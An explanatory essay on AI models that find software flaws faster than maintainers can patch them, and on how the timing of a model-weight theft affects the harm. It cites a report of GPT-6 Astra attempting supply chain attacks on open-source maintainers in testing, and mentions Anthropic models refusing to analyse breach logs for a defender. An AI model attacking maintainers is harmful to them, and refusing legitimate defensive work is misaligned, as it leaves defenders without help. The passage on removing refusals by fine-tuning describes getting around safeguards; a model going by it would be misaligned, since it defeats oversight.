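# When a stolen AI model finds software flaws faster than defenders can fix them

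## How software flaws are found, fixed and exploited, and what a stolen model adds

A software flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that lets someone make it do what its owner forbids, such as crash on command or give a stranger control of the machine. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a flaw to do this. Finding flaws and writing exploits used to be slow work done by a small number of specialists, but in 2026 AI models began to do both on a large scale. When the American AI company Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview in April of that year, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

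Anthropic at first gave the model only to selected companies and open-source developers, so that they could start repairing important software before attackers had anything similar. A thief who copied the model would disrupt that plan. An early theft might do more harm, because a thief in the first month would find flaws that defenders could repair within a year or two. How much the date matters depends on how long flaws last and on what a thief can do with the model that a paying customer cannot.

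### The life of a flaw

A flaw begins as a programmer's mistake and may do no harm for years. Nearly every large video service relies on a library called FFmpeg. Carlini and colleagues traced one of its flaws to 2003, when its developers added support for a common video format. The mistake was harmless until 2010, when reorganising the surrounding code turned it into a vulnerability. Human reviewers and automated testing tools then missed it for sixteen years.

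Flaws also spread when programmers reuse code. One in the operating system FreeBSD, catalogued as CVE-2026-4747, comes from University of Michigan code dating to 2000. MIT repaired its own copy in 2007, according to flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick*, but FreeBSD imported the unrepaired version in 2008 and shipped it for more than 17 years. Mythos Preview found the flaw and wrote an exploit that gave an outsider without a password full control of the machine. FreeBSD released a fix on 26 March 2026. Three days later the security firm Calif publicly demonstrated an exploit it had made with Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model.

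Mythos Preview may have merely retrieved the 2007 repair from its training data, as the blog argues. That would make little difference to anyone who runs FreeBSD, because the flaw was there and a model could lead an attacker to it.

Fixing a flaw found by a model takes a good deal of human work. The model's search produces candidate findings, meaning flaws that no person has yet confirmed. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how security researchers in the company's programme reproduce each problem, judge how serious it is, check whether a fix already exists and send a confidential report to the maintainers, the people who look after the program. The maintainers then have to write and release a repair, or patch, usually with a public advisory. For an early Firefox flaw, one Anthropic researcher confirmed the finding, two colleagues confirmed it again, and the team sent it to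 Firefox's maker, Mozilla, with a proposed patch. By then the model had produced fifty more inputs that crashed the browser.

A patch protects a machine only after it has been installed. Anthropic (2026) counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers have issued a fix, and warns that this does not mean users have widely installed it. The patch gap, the time between a fix's release and its installation on a given machine, varies a lot. Firefox downloads its own updates and needs only a restart. Microsoft issues most Windows fixes on the second Tuesday of the month. Its Autopatch service, which updates whole fleets of office computers, typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90% of them and forces a restart on day 11. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) treat Firefox and Windows as fast cases in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*. Medical devices and industrial controllers often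 have to wait for a scheduled maintenance window.

Security researchers sort flaws by where they stand in this sequence. A zero-day is a flaw that has no fix because the software's maker does not yet know about it. An N-day is a publicly known or fixed flaw that remains on machines without the update. N-days do a large share of the damage. The WannaCry ransomware of 2017 struck 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant fix. N-days are also easier to exploit in one respect, because attackers can study the patch to find the mistake. Working back from a patch to an exploit used to take experts weeks. In a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more. Models have cut the work to hours in some cases.

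Neither term quite covers the period between a confidential report and the patch. During this period, the software's maker knows about the flaw but its users do not, and every machine that runs the software is still vulnerable. An attacker who finds the same flaw independently can use it just like a zero-day. Many flaws are at this stage. By November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of patches for 629.

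### The 90-day convention

Publishing a newly found software flaw warns users but also informs attackers, while keeping quiet lets the software's maker put off the repair indefinitely. The usual compromise is to report the flaw privately to the maker with a deadline, which for years was typically 90 days.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, adopted a *90+30 policy* in 2021. It gave a software maker 90 days to release a patch. If the patch came in time, the team waited another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users could install it. A patch on day 47, for example, meant publication on day 77. If no patch had appeared by day 90, the team normally published anyway, though a maker who was nearly finished could ask for 14 more days. For flaws that attackers were already using, the deadline was seven days. The team later began a trial in which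 it named the maker and the product within about a week of reporting a flaw, while still withholding the technical details (Willis, 2025).

The 90 days always carried some risk that someone else would find the same flaw in the meantime. In November 2026 two of the organisations that report the most serious flaws decided that this risk had grown too large. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that Project Zero would publish every flaw a fixed number of days after reporting it, with few exceptions and whether or not a patch existed. The deadline is 90 days for now, and falls to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. Project Zero also dropped the extra 30 days it had allowed after a patch. Silvanovich argues that attackers with AI models can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so a quiet month after the patch gives users a false sense of secrecy.

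Three days later, Anthropic published *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). For reports made from 1 January 2027, the company allows 30 days for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 days for the rest. Unlike Project Zero, it still generally waits after a patch before publishing full technical details, though the wait is now 30 days instead of 45. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* also allows for a 14-day extension if a maintainer is making progress. Anthropic says it made the change because a flaw that one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. It reports a rising rate of such rediscovery but gives no figure, and the case for worrying about a theft depends heavily on that figure.

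Software makers told Project Zero that suddenly shortening deadlines would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers while the makers were still improving their repair processes, and that some companies might stop trying if they could not meet the deadline. The reduction therefore comes in steps. Some repairs are slow under any policy, such as those that require a change to a technical standard, and Anthropic still negotiates timetables for these case by case.

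### Finding a flaw, exploiting it, and breaking in

News reports about AI and hacking often treat three tasks that need different skills as one. The first is finding a flaw, and the second is writing an exploit for it. Plenty of flaws never get a working exploit, because modern systems have layers of protection that let an attacker cause a crash but not take control. Carlini and colleagues thought the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to exploit. Mythos Preview also found a flaw in a program that keeps a cloud service's customers separate, but failed to write a working exploit for it. One of the browser exploits it did write had to combine four separate flaws.

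An experiment with Firefox shows that a model can be much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Opus 4.6 was already good at finding flaws. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 of its findings, and all of them were real. But when researchers asked it to turn flaws it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine into exploits, it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview, which was also good at finding flaws, succeeded 181 times on the same test. So a model can pass the discovery threshold, the point at which it finds serious flaws in important software faster than people repair them, and still be of limited use to an attacker.

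The third task is intrusion, which means getting into a particular organisation's live network and achieving something there. Sella Nevo, who led a study of model theft at the research organisation RAND, said in an interview that an attacker has to get in, move from machine to machine, overcome encryption and other inner defences, and avoid detection throughout (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*). Software flaws help with all of this, but an intrusion also involves much other work.

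Nevo's example was the SolarWinds operation, which began in 2019 and which investigators attribute to Russian foreign intelligence. The attackers put a backdoor in a software update that 18,000 organisations downloaded, then chose more than 200 of them for closer attention and controlled each of those intrusions by hand. The operation ran for about 14 months before anyone caught it. An attacker with a large stock of exploits would still need the patience and staff to run an operation like this.

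Evaluators test how much of an attack a model can carry out by using cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes many steps. By May 2026, Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's ranges from start to finish, according to Anthropic's Glasswing update. A simulation is easier to attack than a defended company in some ways, but the result makes it unsafe to assume that intrusion will remain human work.

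### What the thief gets

To steal an AI model, a thief copies its weights, a very large file of numbers adjusted during training until the model performs well. The finished weights hold nearly everything the model has learned. RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry about how to protect them. It focused on weights mainly for economic reasons. The computing used to train GPT-4, a leading model of the time, reportedly cost $78 million, while running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. RAND also noted that at least one of the most capable models of the time, and arguably two, had already leaked and could not be recovered, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024.

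Paying customers send requests to the developer's computers and get answers back without having access to the weights, so the developer keeps some control over how they use the model. It can monitor them and close their accounts. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that automatically scans business customers' activity for misuse. The developer can also train the model to refuse requests, though this sometimes annoys defenders. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* (James, 2026) reports that after a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Anthropic's models declined to analyse the attack logs, so Hugging Face used a Chinese model, GLM 5.2, instead.

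A thief who steals the weights can get around all of these controls. The thief runs the model on other computers, where the developer can neither monitor it nor switch it off. The copied weights still include the model's refusals, but Nevo points out that a thief can remove them with fine-tuning, a short round of further training. Unauthorised access is a different problem. In 2026, outsiders got into the restricted Mythos Preview through a chain of breaches at other companies, described in Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. A developer that discovers such access can cut it off, but it cannot recall a copied file.

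### What the thief still lacks

To run a stolen model, a thief needs computers with enough specialised chips to hold it. RAND listed only one other prerequisite, knowledge of the model's internal design, which is harder to keep secret than the weights and which a thief might work out from them. The running costs look modest. Anthropic's search of the operating system OpenBSD took about a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 and turned up several dozen findings, including a flaw in code from 1998. A thief would first have to own or rent suitable hardware, so that price understates the entry cost for a small criminal group, though the entry cost hardly matters for a state.

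A model also relies on the software around it, often called a scaffold or harness, to run programs, try things out and check its results. Carlini and colleagues used a simple scaffold to look for flaws, consisting of an isolated computer, a one-paragraph request, and many copies of the model working in parallel. A reader commenting at Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, quotes a claim that today's models "entail far more than just weights" and need complex tools and infrastructure. This is probably true of a commercial product with millions of users, but it looks overstated for finding flaws. The commenter makes a better point about source code, the human-readable form of a program. Companies that scan their own products can show the model all of it, whereas a thief has it only for open-source software and must otherwise work from the finished program, which is harder.

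Skilled operators are the last item, and their importance is changing fastest. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. The model therefore replaces much of the missing expertise for the first two tasks. A thief who wants to carry out an attack like SolarWinds still needs people who can choose targets and run an operation over months, or a model that can do this for them.

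Despite these shortages, the thief has one large advantage, which is being able to stop sooner than defenders. Defenders have to confirm a flaw, report it, write the patch, and install it on every machine, while an attacker needs only one working exploit and one unpatched machine.

Rodriguez asked Nevo whether a stolen model would lose its value once better ones appeared. Nevo thought it might for a country trying to keep up in AI, but not for someone who wanted to do serious harm, because a model that can do something terrible can still do it after its developer has moved on to a better one. That answer is incomplete for software flaws, because the harm also depends on how many flaws remain unfixed. If defenders have had the same model for a year and have repaired most of the flaws it can find, a stolen copy is just as capable but has far fewer flaws to exploit. If the copy were stolen in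 the first month, nearly all of those flaws would still be open, so the timing of the theft might matter as much as the theft itself.

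## When discovery overtakes repair, and the evidence that it has

The date of a theft matters most if there is a point after which models find serious flaws much faster than people repair them. That point could be defined in two ways. It could be when a model becomes able to find serious flaws in well-defended software and exploit them without human help, or when searchers find more flaws each month than maintainers repair. The term "discovery threshold" refers to the second.

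Either can happen without the other. Opus 4.6 was good at finding flaws in Firefox but poor at exploiting them, so a model like it could overwhelm maintainers long before it became much use to an attacker. A model that could exploit every flaw it found would still not make discovery outpace repair in a product whose maker fixed every reported flaw within days.

If searchers find F real and distinct flaws in a month and maintainers repair R, the backlog of known, unrepaired flaws grows by F − R. With 600 found and 100 repaired, it grows by 500. A thief gains only indirectly from this growth, because a flaw nobody has noticed is just as open to attack as one waiting for a patch. When F is much larger than R, defenders are therefore getting only part of the benefit of having the model first.

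F and R also depend on people's choices. F rises when someone pays for more searching, and R can rise only as fast as reports reach the people who write patches.

### How the AI companies define the capability

OpenAI has the most specific definition, in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Under the April 2025 version, a model reaches the "Critical" cyber level if, with tools, it can "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". A model also qualifies if it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" given only a high-level goal. The definition does not specify how many systems count as "many" or how well defended a "hardened" one has to be.

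Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines the harm more explicitly, though it is vaguer about the skill. Under its September 2025 version, a model reaches the cyber level when it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set no formal cyber threshold and listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate. When Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in 2026, it gave a practical reason. It wrote in May that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model.

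None of these definitions mentions repair, so a company can declare that its model has reached the top level without knowing whether maintainers can fix flaws as fast as the model finds them.

### Dating the capability: April to December 2026

The earliest plausible date for discovery overtaking repair is 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws. In the preceding weeks, the model had found thousands of zero-days. By Anthropic's account, the model found nearly all of the zero-days described in the company's technical post, and wrote many of the exploits, without human steering. In one case, it combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, to gain complete control of a machine from an ordinary user's account.

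This comes close to OpenAI's wording and may satisfy it. It is unclear whether it meets "many" and "all severity levels", because Mythos Preview failed to exploit some of the serious flaws it found, and Anthropic chose which successes to describe.

Five months later, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as its first model to reach the company's own Critical level, according to Gooding in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. The model had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of exploit writing, and found exploitable zero-days in browsers and operating systems on its own.

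A perfect score mostly shows the test has become too easy. A harder test, FrontierCyber, sets goals on real software and hardware, with no planted flaws and no prepared route to success. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the easy, medium and hard tasks. It found and exploited several zero-days that Sol had missed, some in widely used software and mobile systems. But it did not solve most of the medium and hard tasks, and neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". On this evidence, GPT-6 Astra can do what the Critical definition describes against some hardened systems but fails against many others.

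The third date is 1 December, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range. The Last Ones, the range that Mythos Preview had completed by April, simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Zero Energy has stronger security controls. Its designers also left out the deliberate weak path that earlier ranges contained, so a model has to find a route they did not plan. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes two OpenAI models that solved the range in every completed run.

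AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth run (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

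The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to hold for much longer.

Three conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. The safeguards limit what a customer could do with the public version, but a thief can get around them, so a test without them is the relevant one for a stolen model.

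The lack of defenders is a bigger gap, because a real intruder has to avoid detection for the whole 15 hours and Zero Energy did not test that. The setup error's contribution is less clear. GPT-5.6 Sol probably had the same extra help, and if so, the help was not enough by itself.

AISI considers its results to support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. Together with Irregular's results, they suggest that models crossed the capability threshold over the months from April to December 2026. In that time, models went from producing impressive selected examples to succeeding repeatedly under conditions that an outside body had set.

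### Anthropic's open-source count, stage by stage

The best public evidence on how the rates of discovery and repair compare comes from Anthropic's scanning of open-source software. Anthropic publishes a dashboard that counts findings at each stage, from possible flaws flagged by the model to released patches.

The first stage is the candidate finding, which in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) covers every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produced. One of six outside security firms may then check the finding before the maintainer gets a report. On a faster route, Anthropic sends the finding to maintainers without that check, often because they have asked for everything at once.

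On 22 May 2026 the dashboard showed 23,019 candidates, 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patched ones. 1,129 of the reports had gone out unchecked. Maintainers seem to have dealt with the worst problems first. They had patched 75 of the 530 reported flaws that Anthropic estimated were of high or critical severity (14%), but only 22 of the roughly 1,070 less serious ones (about 2%).

By 2 November, Anthropic had counted 37,966 candidates. The outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and judged 6,009 (94.2%) valid. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports across 680 projects, 1,862 by the slower route and 3,225 by the faster one. They had patched 629 flaws.

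The two dates are 164 days apart, or about 5.4 months. Over that time Anthropic's models produced around 2,800 new candidates a month, the number of reported flaws grew by about 650 a month, and maintainers patched about 99 a month.

The average hides a large change. At an intermediate point, on 26 August, the dashboard showed 26,153 candidates and 421 patches.

| Period in 2026 | New candidates per month | Newly patched flaws per month |
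|---|---|---|
| 22 May to 26 August | about 990 | about 103 |
| 26 August to 2 November | about 5,300 | about 93 |
| Whole period | about 2,800 | about 99 |

Over the period, the search sped up more than fivefold while patching stayed flat or slowed slightly. The faster search could reflect better models, more money spent on scanning, or both, and the dashboard does not separate them.

A candidate may be wrong, so 2,800 a month overstates the number of real flaws. But patching would keep pace with discovery only if fewer than 4% of the candidates were real. Even among just the candidates that outside firms have reviewed, human experts confirmed 6,009 flaws, compared with 629 patches.

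A better objection is that maintainers cannot repair flaws that nobody has told them about. By November, about 28,000 of the candidates, three-quarters of the total, had neither been through outside review nor been sent directly to a maintainer. Another 4,100 or so had passed review but had not yet led to a report, although some of these are duplicates. Anthropic itself says human checking is the step that limits the rate. Much of the gap between 2,800 and 99 therefore reflects how quickly Anthropic and its contractors can check findings, and is weak evidence of how quickly maintainers can write patches.

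Maintainers account for part of the delay. They had patched 6% of the flaws reported to them by May and 12% by November, but the number waiting rose from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Some of that increase is ordinary lag, because maintainers had little time to patch flaws reported in late October. In May, Anthropic put the average time to patch a high- or critical-severity flaw at two weeks, but that average can only include flaws already patched, so it leaves out the slow ones. Several maintainers told the company they were short of capacity, and some asked it to report more slowly. It makes little difference to a thief whether the delay lies with maintainers or with Anthropic's review queue.

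### The dispute over the figures

The most persistent critic of these numbers is Patrick Garrity. He is a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities and on which ones attackers use. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he compared the 37,966 findings with 217 fixes and called the result a staggering failure.

The 217 comes from Anthropic's public ledger, which is separate from the dashboard and has one entry for each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. On 2 November the ledger had 7,349 entries. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives Garrity's breakdown: 217 fixed, 4,866 reported, 193 not yet reported, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn. The dashboard's 629 covers every reported flaw for which a maintainer has since released a fix,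 whether or not the maintainer replied. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compares the two records and concludes that the 217 are the part of the 629 that the ledger labels as fixed.

Anthropic does not fully explain why the label lags so far behind. Its usual 45-day wait before publishing details is probably one reason, since a patched flaw may still be labelled "disclosed" during that time, but it does not seem to be the only one. The dashboard already showed 421 patches on 26 August, and the wait for those would have ended by 10 October. If the wait were the only reason, the ledger should have shown around 400 fixes by November.

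Garrity's own tracking suggests that the larger figure is closer to the truth. He searched public records and found 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, more than twice the number marked as fixed in the ledger. Either count is better compared with the number of reported flaws than with all 37,966 candidates, since most candidates never reached anyone who could fix them. Discovery outpaces repair on either count, since 629 patches is 12% of reported flaws and 217 is 4%.

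The dashboard's duplicates do not measure overlap between separate searchers, because its glossary defines a duplicate as an entry that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. Garrity compared two duplicates in the earlier ledger with well over 1,600 in November, and took the difference as evidence that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic held on to them. The earlier ledger also used a different label, "merged", so the two counts are not comparable, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) notes.

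Duplicates and withdrawals make up 28% of the ledger, which makes the headline count of candidates less reliable. If the same share applied to all candidates, the models would have added about 2,000 distinct findings a month instead of 2,800. Anthropic says it removed many duplicates from its total of reported flaws before publishing the November figures, which is why that total was lower than in October.

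Garrity is more convincing about the 94.2% rate. It includes duplicates as valid, along with flaws that maintainers will probably never fix, for example because an attacker can't reach the affected code. The outside firms decide what is valid, and maintainers sometimes disagree later. The rate also covers only the 17% of candidates that the firms have reviewed. Anthropic sends them the most serious candidates first, so the rate for the other 83% could well be lower.

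Part of the rise in the confirmation rate, from 91.4% to 94.2%, comes from changes to old records. By 26 August, the firms had reviewed 5,008 findings and confirmed 4,576, which means they had rejected 432. By 2 November, the number rejected had fallen to 367. New reviews cannot lower that number, so Anthropic must have reversed some earlier rejections or dropped them from the count. The effect is small, but it is a reason not to treat the rise as a sign that the models have become more accurate.

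Severity matters more, because the discovery threshold concerns serious flaws. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares Claude's severity ratings with the maintainers' on ledger entries that both had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Anthropic's dashboard shows a more favorable comparison, in which Claude and the outside firms gave exactly the same rating to 88% of 1,868 findings.

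That second comparison is less reassuring than it looks, because it includes only findings that made it into the ledger, and Anthropic prioritises severe ones for reporting. Of the first 1,752 findings that Claude had rated high or critical, which Anthropic described in May, reviewers confirmed 62.4% at that level. Anthropic says that maintainers apply project-specific rules that Claude does not know about. It still seems reasonable to discount Claude's severe ratings by between a third and a half. Even with that discount, the discovery of serious flaws far outpaces repair.

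The reports that reach a single maintainer can be poor, as they were for curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. In May, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, received five supposedly confirmed findings. Hours of checking turned up one minor vulnerability among them. Anthropic later sent 45 more reports. Of the 34 that curl had published by early November, Stenberg had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and left nine undecided.

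Six out of 25 decided reports is 24%, far below 94%. Curl may be an unusually hard case, and Anthropic had sent many of its recent reports elsewhere without outside review. Even if only 24% of all 3,225 direct reports were real, adding the 1,862 that outside firms had checked would mean that maintainers had received about 2,600 real flaws. They had patched 629, which would leave around 2,000 open, less than half the backlog the dashboard implies.

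False reports also take up time that maintainers would otherwise spend on repairs. Since 26 October, curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only as public postings, because of what the project calls an avalanche of them from all sources. Anthropic is also moving towards checking less before it reports flaws. On 8 October it launched OSS Scanner, which scans a project at its maintainers' request and sends them results that no person has checked.

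Cornelißen's work is some evidence that better checking would help. His AI-assisted search, which is much smaller than Anthropic's, verified each finding before reporting it. It reported 120 findings in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. That is eight reports per project, close to Anthropic's average of about seven and a half, but maintainers fixed a far higher share. The projects and the time allowed may have been quite different, so the comparison is only suggestive. If it holds up, part of the present gap comes from how defenders report flaws, and they could narrow it without hiring many more programmers.

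Everyone in this dispute has a commercial interest. Garrity's September post ends with an advertisement for VulnCheck's products. Cornelißen, who points this out, runs a competing search service. Anthropic sells the models. These interests give more reason to distrust their descriptions than their counts, since the ledger is public and the main numbers agree. Garrity himself accepts that AI is effective at finding vulnerabilities.

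### What partners found in their own code

The dashboard covers only open-source software. Most organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for Mythos Preview, also searched their own code. The balance between finding and fixing flaws may be quite different there, because the company that finds a flaw employs the people who can fix it.

By 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic. Cloudflare, which runs a large network for delivering and protecting websites, had found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

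Some of them also fixed what they found. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. A release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. In a separate programme, business customers used Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own code in three weeks. At that pace they would patch about 3,000 a month, thirty times the open-source rate. Anthropic says the main reason for the difference is that open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and a formal reporting process.

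So software projects don't all cross the discovery threshold at the same time. Discovery had already overtaken repair by May in the open-source projects that Anthropic scans, while Mozilla kept up in Firefox, at least in that release.

Whether the typical partner resembles Mozilla is much less clear. On 6 October, Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reported that Glasswing had helped to uncover more than 100,000 vulnerabilities. The precise figure, at least 129,000, comes from Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), an announcement of wider access for security professionals. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) quotes the breakdown: 129,000 verified flaws from April to July 2026, and another 5,500 from Anthropic's open-source scanning between April and October. More than 33,000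 of the combined total had so far been rated high or critical.

In a survey that only some partners answered, they reported 129,000 verified flaws over four months. That averages about 32,000 a month, more than ten times the rate at which Anthropic's own scanning produced unverified candidates. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, which assumes that the partners who did not answer have similar results, but they may well have less to report. It is also unclear how strictly each partner verified its findings, and outsiders cannot check because partners do not list flaws in their own products on the public ledger.

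By 9 November, the standard public catalogue of software flaws had gained 93,450 entries in 2026, from all sources and for all software. The partners' 129,000 flaws exceed that total by more than a third, so a large share of them cannot have their own entries. Some must be in internal systems or online services, which a company can repair without telling anyone. Others may be minor, share an entry, or still be waiting for a fix.

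Anthropic did not say how many of the 129,000 flaws the partners had repaired. That number would show whether discovery has overtaken repair in commercial software too. If the partners repaired flaws at the same rate as the open-source projects, well over 100,000 would still be unrepaired.

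## The case for a one-time window after the threshold

Programmers introduced most of today's unrepaired flaws over decades when few people were looking for them, so defenders may need to clear the backlog only once. In that case, the worst time for a theft would be soon after models passed the discovery threshold, and that period would not recur.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described such a window in May 2026, saying that the company's models had found tens of thousands of flaws and that developers had fixed only a small fraction of them. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei sidestep question about whether the AI cyber 'freakout' is warranted*, reports Amodei's guess that other AI labs were one to three months behind Anthropic and Chinese models six to twelve. That gap was roughly the time available for repairs, and a theft would give an attacker the model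 before they were done. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Firms Have 6 Months to Patch Software Vulnerabilities* quotes his more hopeful argument that defenders could end up better off than before because there are "only so many bugs to find".

British officials expect a similar adjustment. The Record reports that Ollie Whitehouse of the National Cyber Security Centre warned of a "patch wave", a rush of updates that organisations will have to install as AI tools quickly expose many old flaws. Computer Weekly quotes his prediction of a "forced correction" across all types of software.

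### Sparse and dense search

Until recently, people looking for software flaws could search only a little of the code, because the work needed experts and there was far more software than they could read. Timothée Chauvin, in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, calls this sparse sampling. Attackers and defenders each search a small part of the same code, so they rarely find the same flaws. Defenders have therefore missed nearly all the flaws an attacker finds, and the attacker can use them.

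Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, had already put this logic into a formula. Suppose that a system has N flaws, that an attacker makes enough effort to find A of them, and that a defender makes enough to find D. If each side finds a random selection, independent of the other's, the attacker can expect to hold this many zero-days:

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

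The first factor is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share that the defender has missed. With 10,000 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives these results:

| Flaws each side finds | Found by both | Attacker's zero-days |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 900 |
| 5,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 9,000 | 8,100 | 900 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |

Better search tools help the attacker until each side finds half the flaws, and after that they help the defender. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that defenders gain little by searching, because attackers are unlikely to find the same flaws. His argument holds for the top row of the table but not for the bottom one.

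Garfinkel and Dafoe also found that the defender does better if both sides tend to find the same flaws, and they thought automated tools might make this happen. But their formula treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it. That simplification was reasonable when defenders found few flaws, but it isn't when thousands of reported flaws are waiting for a patch.

Earlier automation did not make search dense. The main technique was fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks it. Fuzzing takes a lot of work to set up, and Chauvin points out that it reaches very little of the code in many important projects. Attackers could also look up which parts nobody had fuzzed and search there. A language model can read whatever code someone gives it, so defenders can search widely without preparing each project by hand. If they found every flaw, attackers would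 have no zero-days left.

The Firefox team used to aim only at making exploits so expensive that few attackers could afford them. After fixing the flaws that Mythos Preview found in the browser, the team concluded in Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* that the defects are finite and that defenders can finally find them all.

The team had seen no type of flaw that people can find but Mythos Preview cannot. It had also seen no type that was beyond the reach of an elite human researcher. The second observation matters more here, because if models were finding flaws beyond human understanding, each new generation of models might expose a new set. Mozilla doubts that this will happen to Firefox, because people designed it in separate parts so they could reason about it. Firefox is close to a best case, though, since it has a paid security team and automatic updates.

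### How much Mythos Preview may have found

Chauvin estimates that Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and tools, probably found 70–80% of the severe flaws in the code it reviewed. If so, no later model will find as many old flaws in that code, because only 20–30% remain. That is between a quarter and about two-fifths of the number defenders have already found.

One reason for the estimate is that nobody had searched most of these projects for flaws before, so the model got the easy ones. Another is that severe flaws are often easy to spot for someone looking for them in the right piece of code, even when they are very hard to exploit. Chauvin cites results from eyeballvul, a study of how well models find flaws in real software, as a sign that severe flaws tend to be superficial. Exceptions include flaws that appear only when two operations happen in an unlucky order, flaws that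 arise when a program uses memory it has already released, and weaknesses in cryptographic protocols. Of these, Chauvin is least sure how many cryptographic weaknesses remain to be found.

In May 2026, Anthropic projected that the candidate flaws it already had from more than 1,000 open-source projects would yield nearly 3,900 confirmed flaws of high or critical severity. If those were the estimated 70–80% of the total, the projects had contained roughly 4,900 to 5,600 such flaws, and about 1,000 to 1,700 were left for later searches.

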